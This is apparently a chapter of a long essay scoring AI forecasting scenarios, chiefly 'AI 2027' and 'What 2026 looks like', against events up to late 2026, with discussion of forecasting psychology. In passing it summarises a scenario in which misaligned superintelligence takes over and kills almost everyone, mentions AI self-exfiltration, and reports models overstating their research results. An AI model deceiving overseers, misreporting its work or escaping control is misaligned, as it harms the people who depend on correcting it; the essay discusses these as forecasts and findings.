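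People also have to work out new manners. In a 1988 book on early electrical communication, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *New Media and the Recurring Crisis of Norms* (2019), the historian Carolyn Marvin writes that new practices are "improvised out of old practices that no longer work in new settings". In 1905 the magazine Telephony described how maddening it was for a hostess when guests answered her invitation by telephone, especially if they rang in the middle of the dinner. Nobody could have predicted that quarrel from the telephone's design, because it depended on what people already considered polite.

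Marvin's work also helps explain the failed hopes for the telegraph. Enthusiasts noticed only the physical barriers between peoples and assumed that friendship would follow once these were gone. The Frailest Thing's *Utopias of Communication* repeats Marvin's example of Thomas Stevens, a British telegraph operator in Persia. The line kept operators like him in touch with other Europeans up to two thousand miles away, and he valued it as a relief from Persia rather than a way to get to know the country.

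Gooday concludes that nobody can forecast information technology far ahead because users have too much influence on it. Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, had to rewrite his book about the future of computing a year after it came out, because the sudden popularity of the internet had forced the company to reorganise its software business. But Gooday also implies that nobody in the 1960s predicted that computers would become personal devices for entertainment or communication, when Licklider and Taylor predicted communication by computer in 1968 and Leinster had imagined both uses in 1946.

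People mostly foresaw effects where the people involved had the same motive or few ways to respond. Cotton merchants, for example, all wanted to profit from price differences, so the cable narrowed those differences, as the Evening Post had predicted. People under Lana's airship could do nothing to stop it. Heinlein foresaw the arms race but not the nuclear stalemate, which depended on how governments responded to each other's weapons. Asimov was generous in crediting him with predicting the stalemate, because in Heinlein's story the two armed powers go to war.

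## AI scenarios of 2021 and 2025 compared with events

Some AI researchers now describe what they expect in a *scenario narrative*, a dated, step-by-step story of a future they consider a serious possibility. Daniel Kokotajlo published one in August 2021 and led the team that published another, "AI 2027", in April 2025. Many of the dates in both have now passed, so readers can check whether the scenarios repeat the errors of older visions.

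In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo explained that he wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, then wrote the most plausible 2023 he could think of to follow it, and so on. He pointed out that most authors choose an ending first and arrange the story to reach it. Working forwards should avoid some of the drama that made Čapek's and Wells's endings so inaccurate, but Kokotajlo still had to make up many details, and several times he kept an implausible one because he could think of nothing better.

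Both scenarios are partly early forecasts. When Kokotajlo wrote the first, the language model GPT-3 had existed for a year and chatbots in China already had about 10 million active users. Predicting better chatbots a few years ahead is a much easier test than the one Cyrano faced, because he wrote more than two centuries before any machine could play back a voice. The later chapters of "AI 2027" are still early visions, because they describe AI systems that do research better than any human.

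### The story written in 2021

In Kokotajlo's first story, chatbots arrive in 2022, excitement about them peaks in 2023 and fades in 2024, and AI assistants become useful in 2026. Meanwhile, AI-written propaganda and censorship divide the internet. The table compares the story's main claims with events.

| Year | Claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | | | |
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into entertaining but shallow chatbots | ChatGPT came out that November | Right |
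| 2024 | Nobody trains a much bigger model | Companies worked on efficiency but also trained some bigger models | Half |
| 2025 | Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | "Reasoning" models work this way | Right |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | A program called Cicero did so in 2022, with some help from anonymity | Half |
| 2026 | Assistants do serious paid work | They do | Right |
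| 2026 | Training on games makes this possible | Developers used coding, mathematics and web research problems | Wrong |
| **Economy and society** | | | |
| 2023 | Revenue covers training costs within about a year | OpenAI's did | Right |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | The US restricted exports in 2022 | Half |
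| 2024 | AI propaganda becomes a powerful political force | There is little sign of this | Wrong |
| 2026 | The internet splits into four ideological territories | It has not | Wrong |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | More than a billion people use AI | Right |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk freely about their feelings and demand justice | Some companies allow more open answers than before | Half |

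On these marks, Kokotajlo scores 4 out of 6 for technology and 3 out of 7 for the economy and society. In an aside about campaigning in 2024, he seems to have assumed that Kamala Harris would win the presidency.

He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged anyone who held this against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021. In a later note he added that he had thought advanced AI was as likely to arrive before about 2029 as after. In his unfinished chapter on 2027, AI took over the world. He left it out because he found that part difficult and confusing to write, so judgments of the published essay's accuracy do not cover his boldest claims.

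### Friendly and hostile marks

The most systematic outside grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). It grades 35 claims from the chapters on 2022 to 2024, using the scale that Arb Research had applied to Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

| Chapter | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

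Kokotajlo was right 73% of the time (19 of 26) if the nine claims in the middle column are left out, and 54% of the time (19 of 35) if they count as wrong. The three science fiction writers scored 44% and 37% by the same two methods, but they were predicting at least thirty years ahead, while he was predicting one to three. Even over that short span, the share of his claims marked right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

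The grader spent about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland. Lifland was about to publish "AI 2027" with Kokotajlo, so the grading was not completely independent. The grader's impression was that claims about technology had been more accurate than claims about society.

A forum user called scruiser, writing in a thread that mocked "AI 2027", called this grading far too generous. The grader thought the prediction about training costs was among Kokotajlo's most impressive, but scruiser replied that AI companies were still losing money on every customer. Kokotajlo had written about revenue, not profit. He had put the cost of training the largest models at hundreds of millions of dollars, and by the end of 2023 OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year. The prediction was right as worded, but it did not mean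 that the business was profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion ("OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen", The Next Web, November 2026).

Scruiser also objected that safety researchers had made one prediction "true" by setting up artificial tests in which AI systems misbehave. The objection is unfair to Kokotajlo, who had predicted both the contrived tests and the disagreement about what their results meant. The comment covers only a few claims and has no overall score, so it is mainly useful for showing where a sceptical grader would be stricter.

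Kokotajlo assessed his essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He thought he had correctly predicted the move from chatbots to models that reason in text and then to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, but he admitted some luck with the exact years. He had not worked out how expensive it would be for an assistant to process a video game's images, or how little extra revenue this would bring in. Robida and Forster made the same mistake about cost with the screens they imagined.

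Kokotajlo was less certain about propaganda. He told Collier that he had probably been wrong, but that AI's influence might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people running the campaigns would hide it. That is possible, but an effect nobody can detect can't be counted as a correct prediction. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" but lists the propaganda among the exceptions.

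### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, used the same year-by-year method, and also drew on measured trends, war games and comments from experts. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent:

- **2025:** AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research.
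- **2026:** AI automates much of the coding at OpenBrain. China concentrates its AI research in one national effort. Late in the year, cheaper models start to take some jobs.
- **Early 2027:** China steals one of OpenBrain's models. In March OpenBrain has AI that codes better than its best engineers.
- **Late 2027:** AI takes over AI research, which speeds up enormously, as in Good's intelligence explosion. The resulting superintelligence does not share its makers' goals.

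The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control, though a few of them hold most of the power.

The authors thought the story in *AI 2027* could happen, but would probably take longer. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had aimed for the most plausible story they could write in that much detail. Its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time they published. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. Someone can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think a later date more likely than not. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one author put the story's speed at roughly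 his 80th percentile, meaning he had seen about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

| Due | Claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | | | |
| Mid-2025 | Agents can order food online but few people use them | ChatGPT's agent, released in July, fitted this well | Right |
| Mid-2025 | AI scores 65% on a test of using a computer | 62% in late September and 70% in October | Right |
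| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 74.5%, and still only 81% at the end of the year | Wrong |
| Late 2025 | AI trained to code also becomes good at hacking | Anthropic reported this in April 2026 | Right |
| **Economy and society** | | | |
| Late 2025 | The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion | Right |
| Late 2025 | One company leads its rivals by 3 to 9 months | The top American companies were within about 2 months of each other | Wrong |
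| 2026 | The Pentagon starts hiring the leading company directly | It hired Anthropic in 2025 and blacklisted it in 2026 | Half |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its companies' AI projects | There was no sign of this by August | Wrong |
| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | About 4 months | Right |
| End of 2026 | The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year | OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November | Right |

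The computer-use scores come from *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent check from October 2025. The forecast counts as right because the predicted scores were reached only about a month late. The latest revenue figure comes from "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (Fortune, December 2026).

This gives 3 out of 4 for technology and 3½ out of 6 for the economy and society. The second score depends heavily on two claims about revenue, which could be extrapolated from a measured trend. Extrapolation was also the most accurate method in Mullins's study of older forecasts. Claims about what governments and competitors would decide were less accurate.

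Some other social claims are too vague to mark strictly. For example, "AI 2027" predicted that many companies would find ways to use agents in their work. According to "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (Fortune, December 2026), about a quarter of US businesses use AI of any kind. In a Gallup survey, "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but 16% said they use it daily.

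### Measuring the speed of events

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, "AI 2027", in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when "AI 2027" came out in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so it took about six months instead of two, or a third of the predicted speed.

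The authors grouped the predictions into categories and combined these to estimate that progress overall was at about 65% of the predicted speed. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the 65% figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule and which they considered less informative than AI's abilities. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

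In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the story's speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. The authors then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down.

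The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors themselves graded progress on the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, at only 17% of what they had predicted.

AI Futures Project (2026) replied that this mark was arguably too harsh. The group acknowledged that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping when it wrote the story. A later trial by the evaluator METR found that experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The group therefore lowered its estimate for the start of the story, which made the progress since then look small. Forecasters in the seven older cases rarely misjudged the present in this way, because it was easier to know how well a phonograph worked in 1878 than how much an AI tool helps a programmer.

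By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised the overall speed to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This figure is hard to compare with the earlier one because they had also dropped expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI had missed badly. The largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure. Other surveys do find strong opinions about AI. "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, though people can hold it without thinking about AI very often.

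### Two independent checks

The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), made by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the authors, follows 53 predictions. By April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, together 51% of the total. Another 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. The tracker has no category for failed predictions, so a wrong one can only be "behind" or "emerging".

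According to the tracker, AI's abilities mostly arrived later than the story predicted, while its dangers arrived earlier. The main example of an early danger is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in April 2026 although nobody had trained it specifically to hack. The tracker matches this to a more advanced model in the story's chapters on early 2027, so it counts this as about a year early.

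FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches the same event to a passage about late 2025, which would mean the event happened a few months later than the scenario predicted. That passage fits better because it describes hacking as a by-product of learning to code. FutureSearch associates the story's early-2027 model with a different ability, surviving and copying itself outside the company, which Mythos Preview had not shown.

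FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed to the research behind "AI 2027" but expected slower progress, so their praise is more informative than a supporter's would be. They found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and later events, though some are loose. For example, officials in the story sideline individual employees who worry about AI safety. In February 2026, the US defence secretary labelled all of Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. In both cases a government treats safety concerns as disloyalty, but in the story the government grows closer to its leading AI company instead of blacklisting it.

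### How the authors changed their minds

The authors have kept revising their forecasts of when AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers. The table gives their median dates. Their definition of this ability became slightly less demanding after 2025, and Kokotajlo's first date is for advanced AI in general.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
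| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 | 2031 |

Progress in 2025 was a little slower than the AI Futures Project had expected, and the group also improved its models. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts back towards earlier dates. FutureSearch reports that the reasons included faster growth in the length of tasks AI could do, and how well new coding agents performed in real work.

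In August Kokotajlo added a simpler calculation. He guessed that AI already made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would mean about 20 times normal speed. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4¼ doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If it doubled every 3½ months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after some adjustment, the date would be November 2027. The date therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, which is estimated largely from employees' impressions of their own productivity.

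The largest change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, which was five months ahead of the story. They all now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had thought there was only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

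By another measure, AI is still behind the story. METR tracks the *time horizon* of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasting model behind the story's pace implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, 80% of the time. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, at a 50% success rate. METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, reaching 120 hours would take almost eight months more, and longer at the 80% success rate. The comparison is rough, because METR used new, harder tasks and AI companies have stronger models that they have not released.

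### AI research done by AI

The central claim of "AI 2027" is that AI will take over AI research and that superintelligence will follow within months. Nobody can score this yet, because the story sets it in 2027. The evidence on whether AI can take over AI research is mixed. METR reported in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. But in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (Epoch AI, October 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better, but still did not fully solve the task.

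Both results could be correct, since research involves choosing which ideas to try as well as coding and testing them. AI could greatly speed up the coding and testing while people still did most of the choosing. In the story, AI eventually does both.

There is even less evidence for the second half of the claim. The authors now give a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all mental work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's finding is only about AI research. Many people who expect slower progress already accept that AI may automate that research, but they doubt this would quickly produce expert AI in other fields, because AI would still need data from those fields, and that data may be slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part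 of Anthropic's acceleration.

Kokotajlo debated the question with the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Events before 2029 may not show whose odds were better, since neither considered the outcome certain. Their forecasts for 2027 are easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

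## How much weight an AI scenario deserves

The later chapters of "AI 2027" describe events that have not happened yet, so readers have to decide how far to trust them. The record of older visions suggests an argument for discounting what such scenarios say about society:

1. People who described future technologies were poor at predicting their social effects.
2. AI scenarios resemble those older descriptions.
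3. The social claims in AI scenarios therefore deserve little trust.

There is good evidence that predictions about the economy and culture have a poor record. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, for example, were right about these only 35% of the time, compared with 51% for technology. But a one-in-three chance of being right is still too high to ignore. The record is also a reason to doubt predictions of particular effects, but the actual effects could still be large. Heinlein missed nuclear deterrence, which shaped relations between the great powers for decades.

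### How similar AI scenarios are to older visions

The resemblance between AI scenarios and older visions is easier to dispute. Karnofsky points out that the three science fiction writers mostly guessed off the cuff, whereas his colleagues spent thousands of hours on reports about advanced AI. Many of these colleagues had also practised calibration, learning to give probabilities that match how often they are right. He thinks going from almost no effort to moderate effort should make a big difference.

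Critics can reply that effort and expertise did little to make earlier forecasts more accurate, including those by the governments and institutes in Mullins's study. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has tested political forecasters since the 1980s, said in a 2015 Edge class that when forecasting five years ahead, it is very hard for anyone to do much better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Forecasters who manage to do so are no more accurate than a simple rule that extends past trends.

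Expertise has improved some long-range forecasts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

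A short lesson in method can improve forecasts over a few months. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to receive no training or about 45 minutes of training in either probability or building scenarios. The volunteers then estimated the chances of political events, such as Silvio Berlusconi losing office before 2012. On the scoring scale, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst, and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Among people working alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Over the whole year, both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training helped more.

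These questions stayed open for 102 days on average, while "AI 2027" made claims about the next few years. Its near-term claims therefore deserve more trust than a novelist's guess about the next century, but less than a trained forecaster's estimate for the next few months. Trust should also vary by claim, since the scenario has predicted revenue, which followed a trend, more accurately than government decisions.

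### Ten likely steps

A scenario can also be improbable simply because it is long. Under the *conjunction rule*, several events together can never be more probable than any one of them. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even if each step has a 95% chance, the whole scenario has only about a 60% chance.

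The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people break this rule. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a description fits Linda and treat the answer as a probability.

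Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how people judge scenarios at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

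The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the analysts could not have taken the shorter version to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each group saw only one version.

Another of the 1983 experiments suggests why extra detail is so persuasive. Students were asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% chose the combination. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% did. The students were evidently responding to the link between age and heart attacks. A scenario is full of such links, since each event is meant to bring about the next.

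Statistical training and rewording the question can both reduce the error. On one version of the Linda question, only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. People also make it much less often when they estimate how many people out of a group fit each description. Some psychologists conclude that many of the original students took "probable" to mean something like "plausible". That is a reasonable explanation for the answers about Linda, but it works less well for the analysts in Istanbul, who chose their answers from a scale of percentages.

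Yudkowsky has also argued against generalising from fictional evidence, as people do when they bring up *The Terminator* in a discussion about AI. The film's events are fictional, so they are not a sample of real events. People who have seen it tend to start from its picture of the future and adjust it, when they should start from what they know. A storyteller also can't express uncertainty the way a forecaster can. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20% probability.

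"AI 2027" partly avoids this objection because it provides probabilities and supporting research alongside its story. But most readers will mainly remember the story, and a vivid account of Chinese spies stealing an AI model is not evidence that they will steal one.

### Imagining many futures

Reading several scenarios may not stop people from being carried away by one. In a similar exercise, Tetlock asked political experts to imagine different ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome can happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

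The experts had started to imagine particular routes, such as Quebec leaving and Alberta then moving closer to the United States. Each route seemed plausible as they imagined it, and they found it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind. They also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. Someone whose probabilities add up to 158% can divide each one by 1.58, which turns a 40% chance into about 25%, but this only makes the numbers consistent.

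The exercise misled "foxes" most, especially those who specialised in the country concerned. Foxes are Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, while "hedgehogs" apply one big theory to everything. Foxes usually forecast better, partly because they learn more from surprises. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that after an unexpected result, foxes changed their estimates by 59% of the amount the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But in this exercise, the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them.

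This seems to conflict with the later tournament, where scenario training improved accuracy. But that training warned people about probabilities that add up to more than 100% and about predicting too much change, which may be why it helped.

There is little evidence about how scenarios affect business planning. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used them. Yet Phadnis (2017) found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students as subjects. Two of them measured its effect on confidence, with opposite results.

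### What can survive when the details fail

People often write scenarios for purposes other than prediction. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought scenarios could provide "ersatz experience" of situations with no precedent, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). Axios also quotes Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic, who think that scenarios often give too broad a view of the future to be useful and that forecasts give too narrow a view. Forecasters answer only the questions someone thought to ask, which is why RAND's 1964 survey missed general-purpose computing.

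Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing out a complete story made them notice questions and connections they had missed. The claim that AI will speed up AI research leaves out who would have access to the new models, whether a rival could steal them and who could order the company to stop. An author who has to describe what happens the next month has to answer these questions. Even if the answers are wrong, readers learn that someone needs to think about the questions.

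Tetlock also recommends scenarios about the past. In another Edge session he said that people forget how uncertain they once were, and that imagining how events could have gone differently helps them remember. A reader who thinks the Picturephone was obviously going to fail could try to write a convincing history in which it succeeded.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They also warn that people who judge probabilities by telling stories will underrate outcomes that can happen in many different ways, each of them unlikely. Suppose four mutually exclusive stories end in the same disaster, and each has an 11% chance. Each story is probably false, but together they give the disaster a 44% chance.

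A scenario's core claim can be right even if most of its details are wrong. Heinlein was right about the arms race, although the radioactive dust he imagined never became a standard weapon. But the author has to say in advance which claim is the core, or anyone could rescue a failed scenario by picking out whatever came true. The core claim of "AI 2027" is that AI takes over AI research and makes it much faster. That could still be right if China never steals a model, but it would be wrong if AI did most of the research and progress hardly sped up.

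Encouraging people to prepare can also do harm. The interwar air-raid estimates may have made Hitler's threats more effective, and a story meant to warn about an AI race between the United States and China could encourage that race.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative to "AI 2027" came out in the same month, April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. In slides of the same name, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals begin using the products to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt to what the technology makes possible.

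Each stage takes time, so better AI models don't immediately change the economy. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. The journalist Derek Thompson lists other patterns that Narayanan and Kapoor consider normal. New technologies often create financial bubbles, destroy some jobs while creating others, and cause accidents until regulators catch up, as happened in American coal mining.

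The two groups discussed their differences in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They disagreed mainly about what limits progress. Kokotajlo's group expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would keep progress slow.

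Some of the group had spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years, and were surprised not to find one. They all expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. The proofs of 2026 already make this look too cautious, at least for mathematics, and the forecasts behind "AI 2027" have since moved to earlier dates.

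Narayanan and Kapoor's view also rests on a story about the past, in which electricity and the internet are the right precedents for AI. Other precedents would lead to different conclusions. The atomic bomb, for example, changed warfare within a month of its first test, without millions of people having to learn to use it. People who expect either gradual or sudden change can therefore find a precedent for it. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that AI is not necessarily normal even if its effects arrive gradually at first and it grew out of earlier technologies.

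Precedents help least with the central disagreement, which is about AI improving itself, because earlier technologies such as electricity could not do research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thinks this would overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

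On the other hand, electricity did spread slowly, while nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade. So far, few US employees use AI at work every day, which fits a gradual spread, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fits the other view better.

The two groups found it easier to agree on policy. Both want independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on giving current AI systems control of nuclear weapons and other critical systems. These proposals don't depend on which account of the past is right.

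### Experiments on technologies that do not exist yet

Researchers could test some social effects of a technology in advance. In *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon propose placing people in a simulated future, randomly varying one feature of it and measuring what they do. The simulation can be a written description, a mock app, virtual reality or a physical set. In one experiment, participants took orders from a robot boss while an experimenter watched through cameras and controlled its decisions.

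In their studies, Rahwan and colleagues asked people what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but they preferred to buy one that put its passengers first. A conflict like this is hard to predict from the car's design, and a carmaker or regulator would want to know about it before the cars went on sale.

The method has three main weaknesses:

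- **Participants** may be wrong about how they would react to something unfamiliar.
- **The technology** may turn out differently. About twenty years ago, surveys asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their mental abilities, but the technology did not develop in that direction.
- **Society** may change in the meantime. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

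Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that already have at least a small prototype, and effects that are moderate and appear quickly. They advise against designing experiments around the most sweeping AI scenarios and suggest narrower subjects, such as AI that decides which patients to treat first.

Laboratory experiments leave out many of the effects that earlier forecasters missed, such as Asimov's parking problem, because they usually involve a few people for an hour or so. Even AT&T's office trial of the Picturephone did not reveal how few people would pay for one. A trial that varied the price and the number of people a user could call might have done better. Researchers could test one step of "AI 2027", for example by asking former officials to decide whether to halt a project after seeing evidence that its AI was deceiving them, but they could not test how two governments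 would respond to each other over a year. Rahwan and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how well such experiments predict real behaviour.

### Separate weights for function, date and social effects

Because a scenario's claims differ so much in reliability, a reader can give each kind its own weight. One simple method is to mix the author's estimate with the share of similar claims that were right in the past:

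reader's estimate = *w* × author's estimate + (1 − *w*) × past rate

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the author's evidence adds to the past record. The scenario, the author's estimates and the weights in the table are invented. The past rates for technology and for the economy or culture are those of the three science fiction writers. The past rate for the date is how often Mullins found that extending measured trends gave the right answer.

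| | Claim | Author's estimate | Past rate | Weight | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | By 2035, AI can do the work of the best AI researchers | 90% | 51% | 0.7 | 78% |
| Date | It can do so by the end of 2027 | 60% | 48% | 0.5 | 54% |
| Social effect | If so, the government takes over the leading AI company within a year | 70% | 35% | 0.2 | 42% |

The function gets the highest weight because working systems already do part of the job and researchers can measure their progress. The date gets less because a small change in the assumed rate of progress can move it by many months. The government's decision gets the least because it depends on how companies, voters and other countries respond. A reader could defend somewhat different weights. The past rates are only a rough guide because most of the older predictions looked much further ahead.

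The author's estimates imply a 42% chance (60% × 70%) that AI reaches this level by the end of 2027 and the government then takes over. The reader's estimates imply about 23% (54% × 42%). The reader's result would be 19% if they ignored the author's social estimate and 38% if they accepted it in full.

The reader also has to consider rival scenarios. Suppose another author is 70% confident that the government would leave the company alone, and a third is 70% confident that it would shut the company down. The formula gives each of the three outcomes a 42% chance, which adds up to 126%. Tetlock's experts made the same mistake about Canada. If no other outcome is possible, the reader has to scale each chance down to about 33%, and the chance of the original story falls to 18%.

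A government could reasonably decide that 18% is too low to justify planning only for a takeover. It would still need to plan for AI that can do the work of the best researchers, because the 54% chance of having it by the end of 2027 is the same in all three stories.
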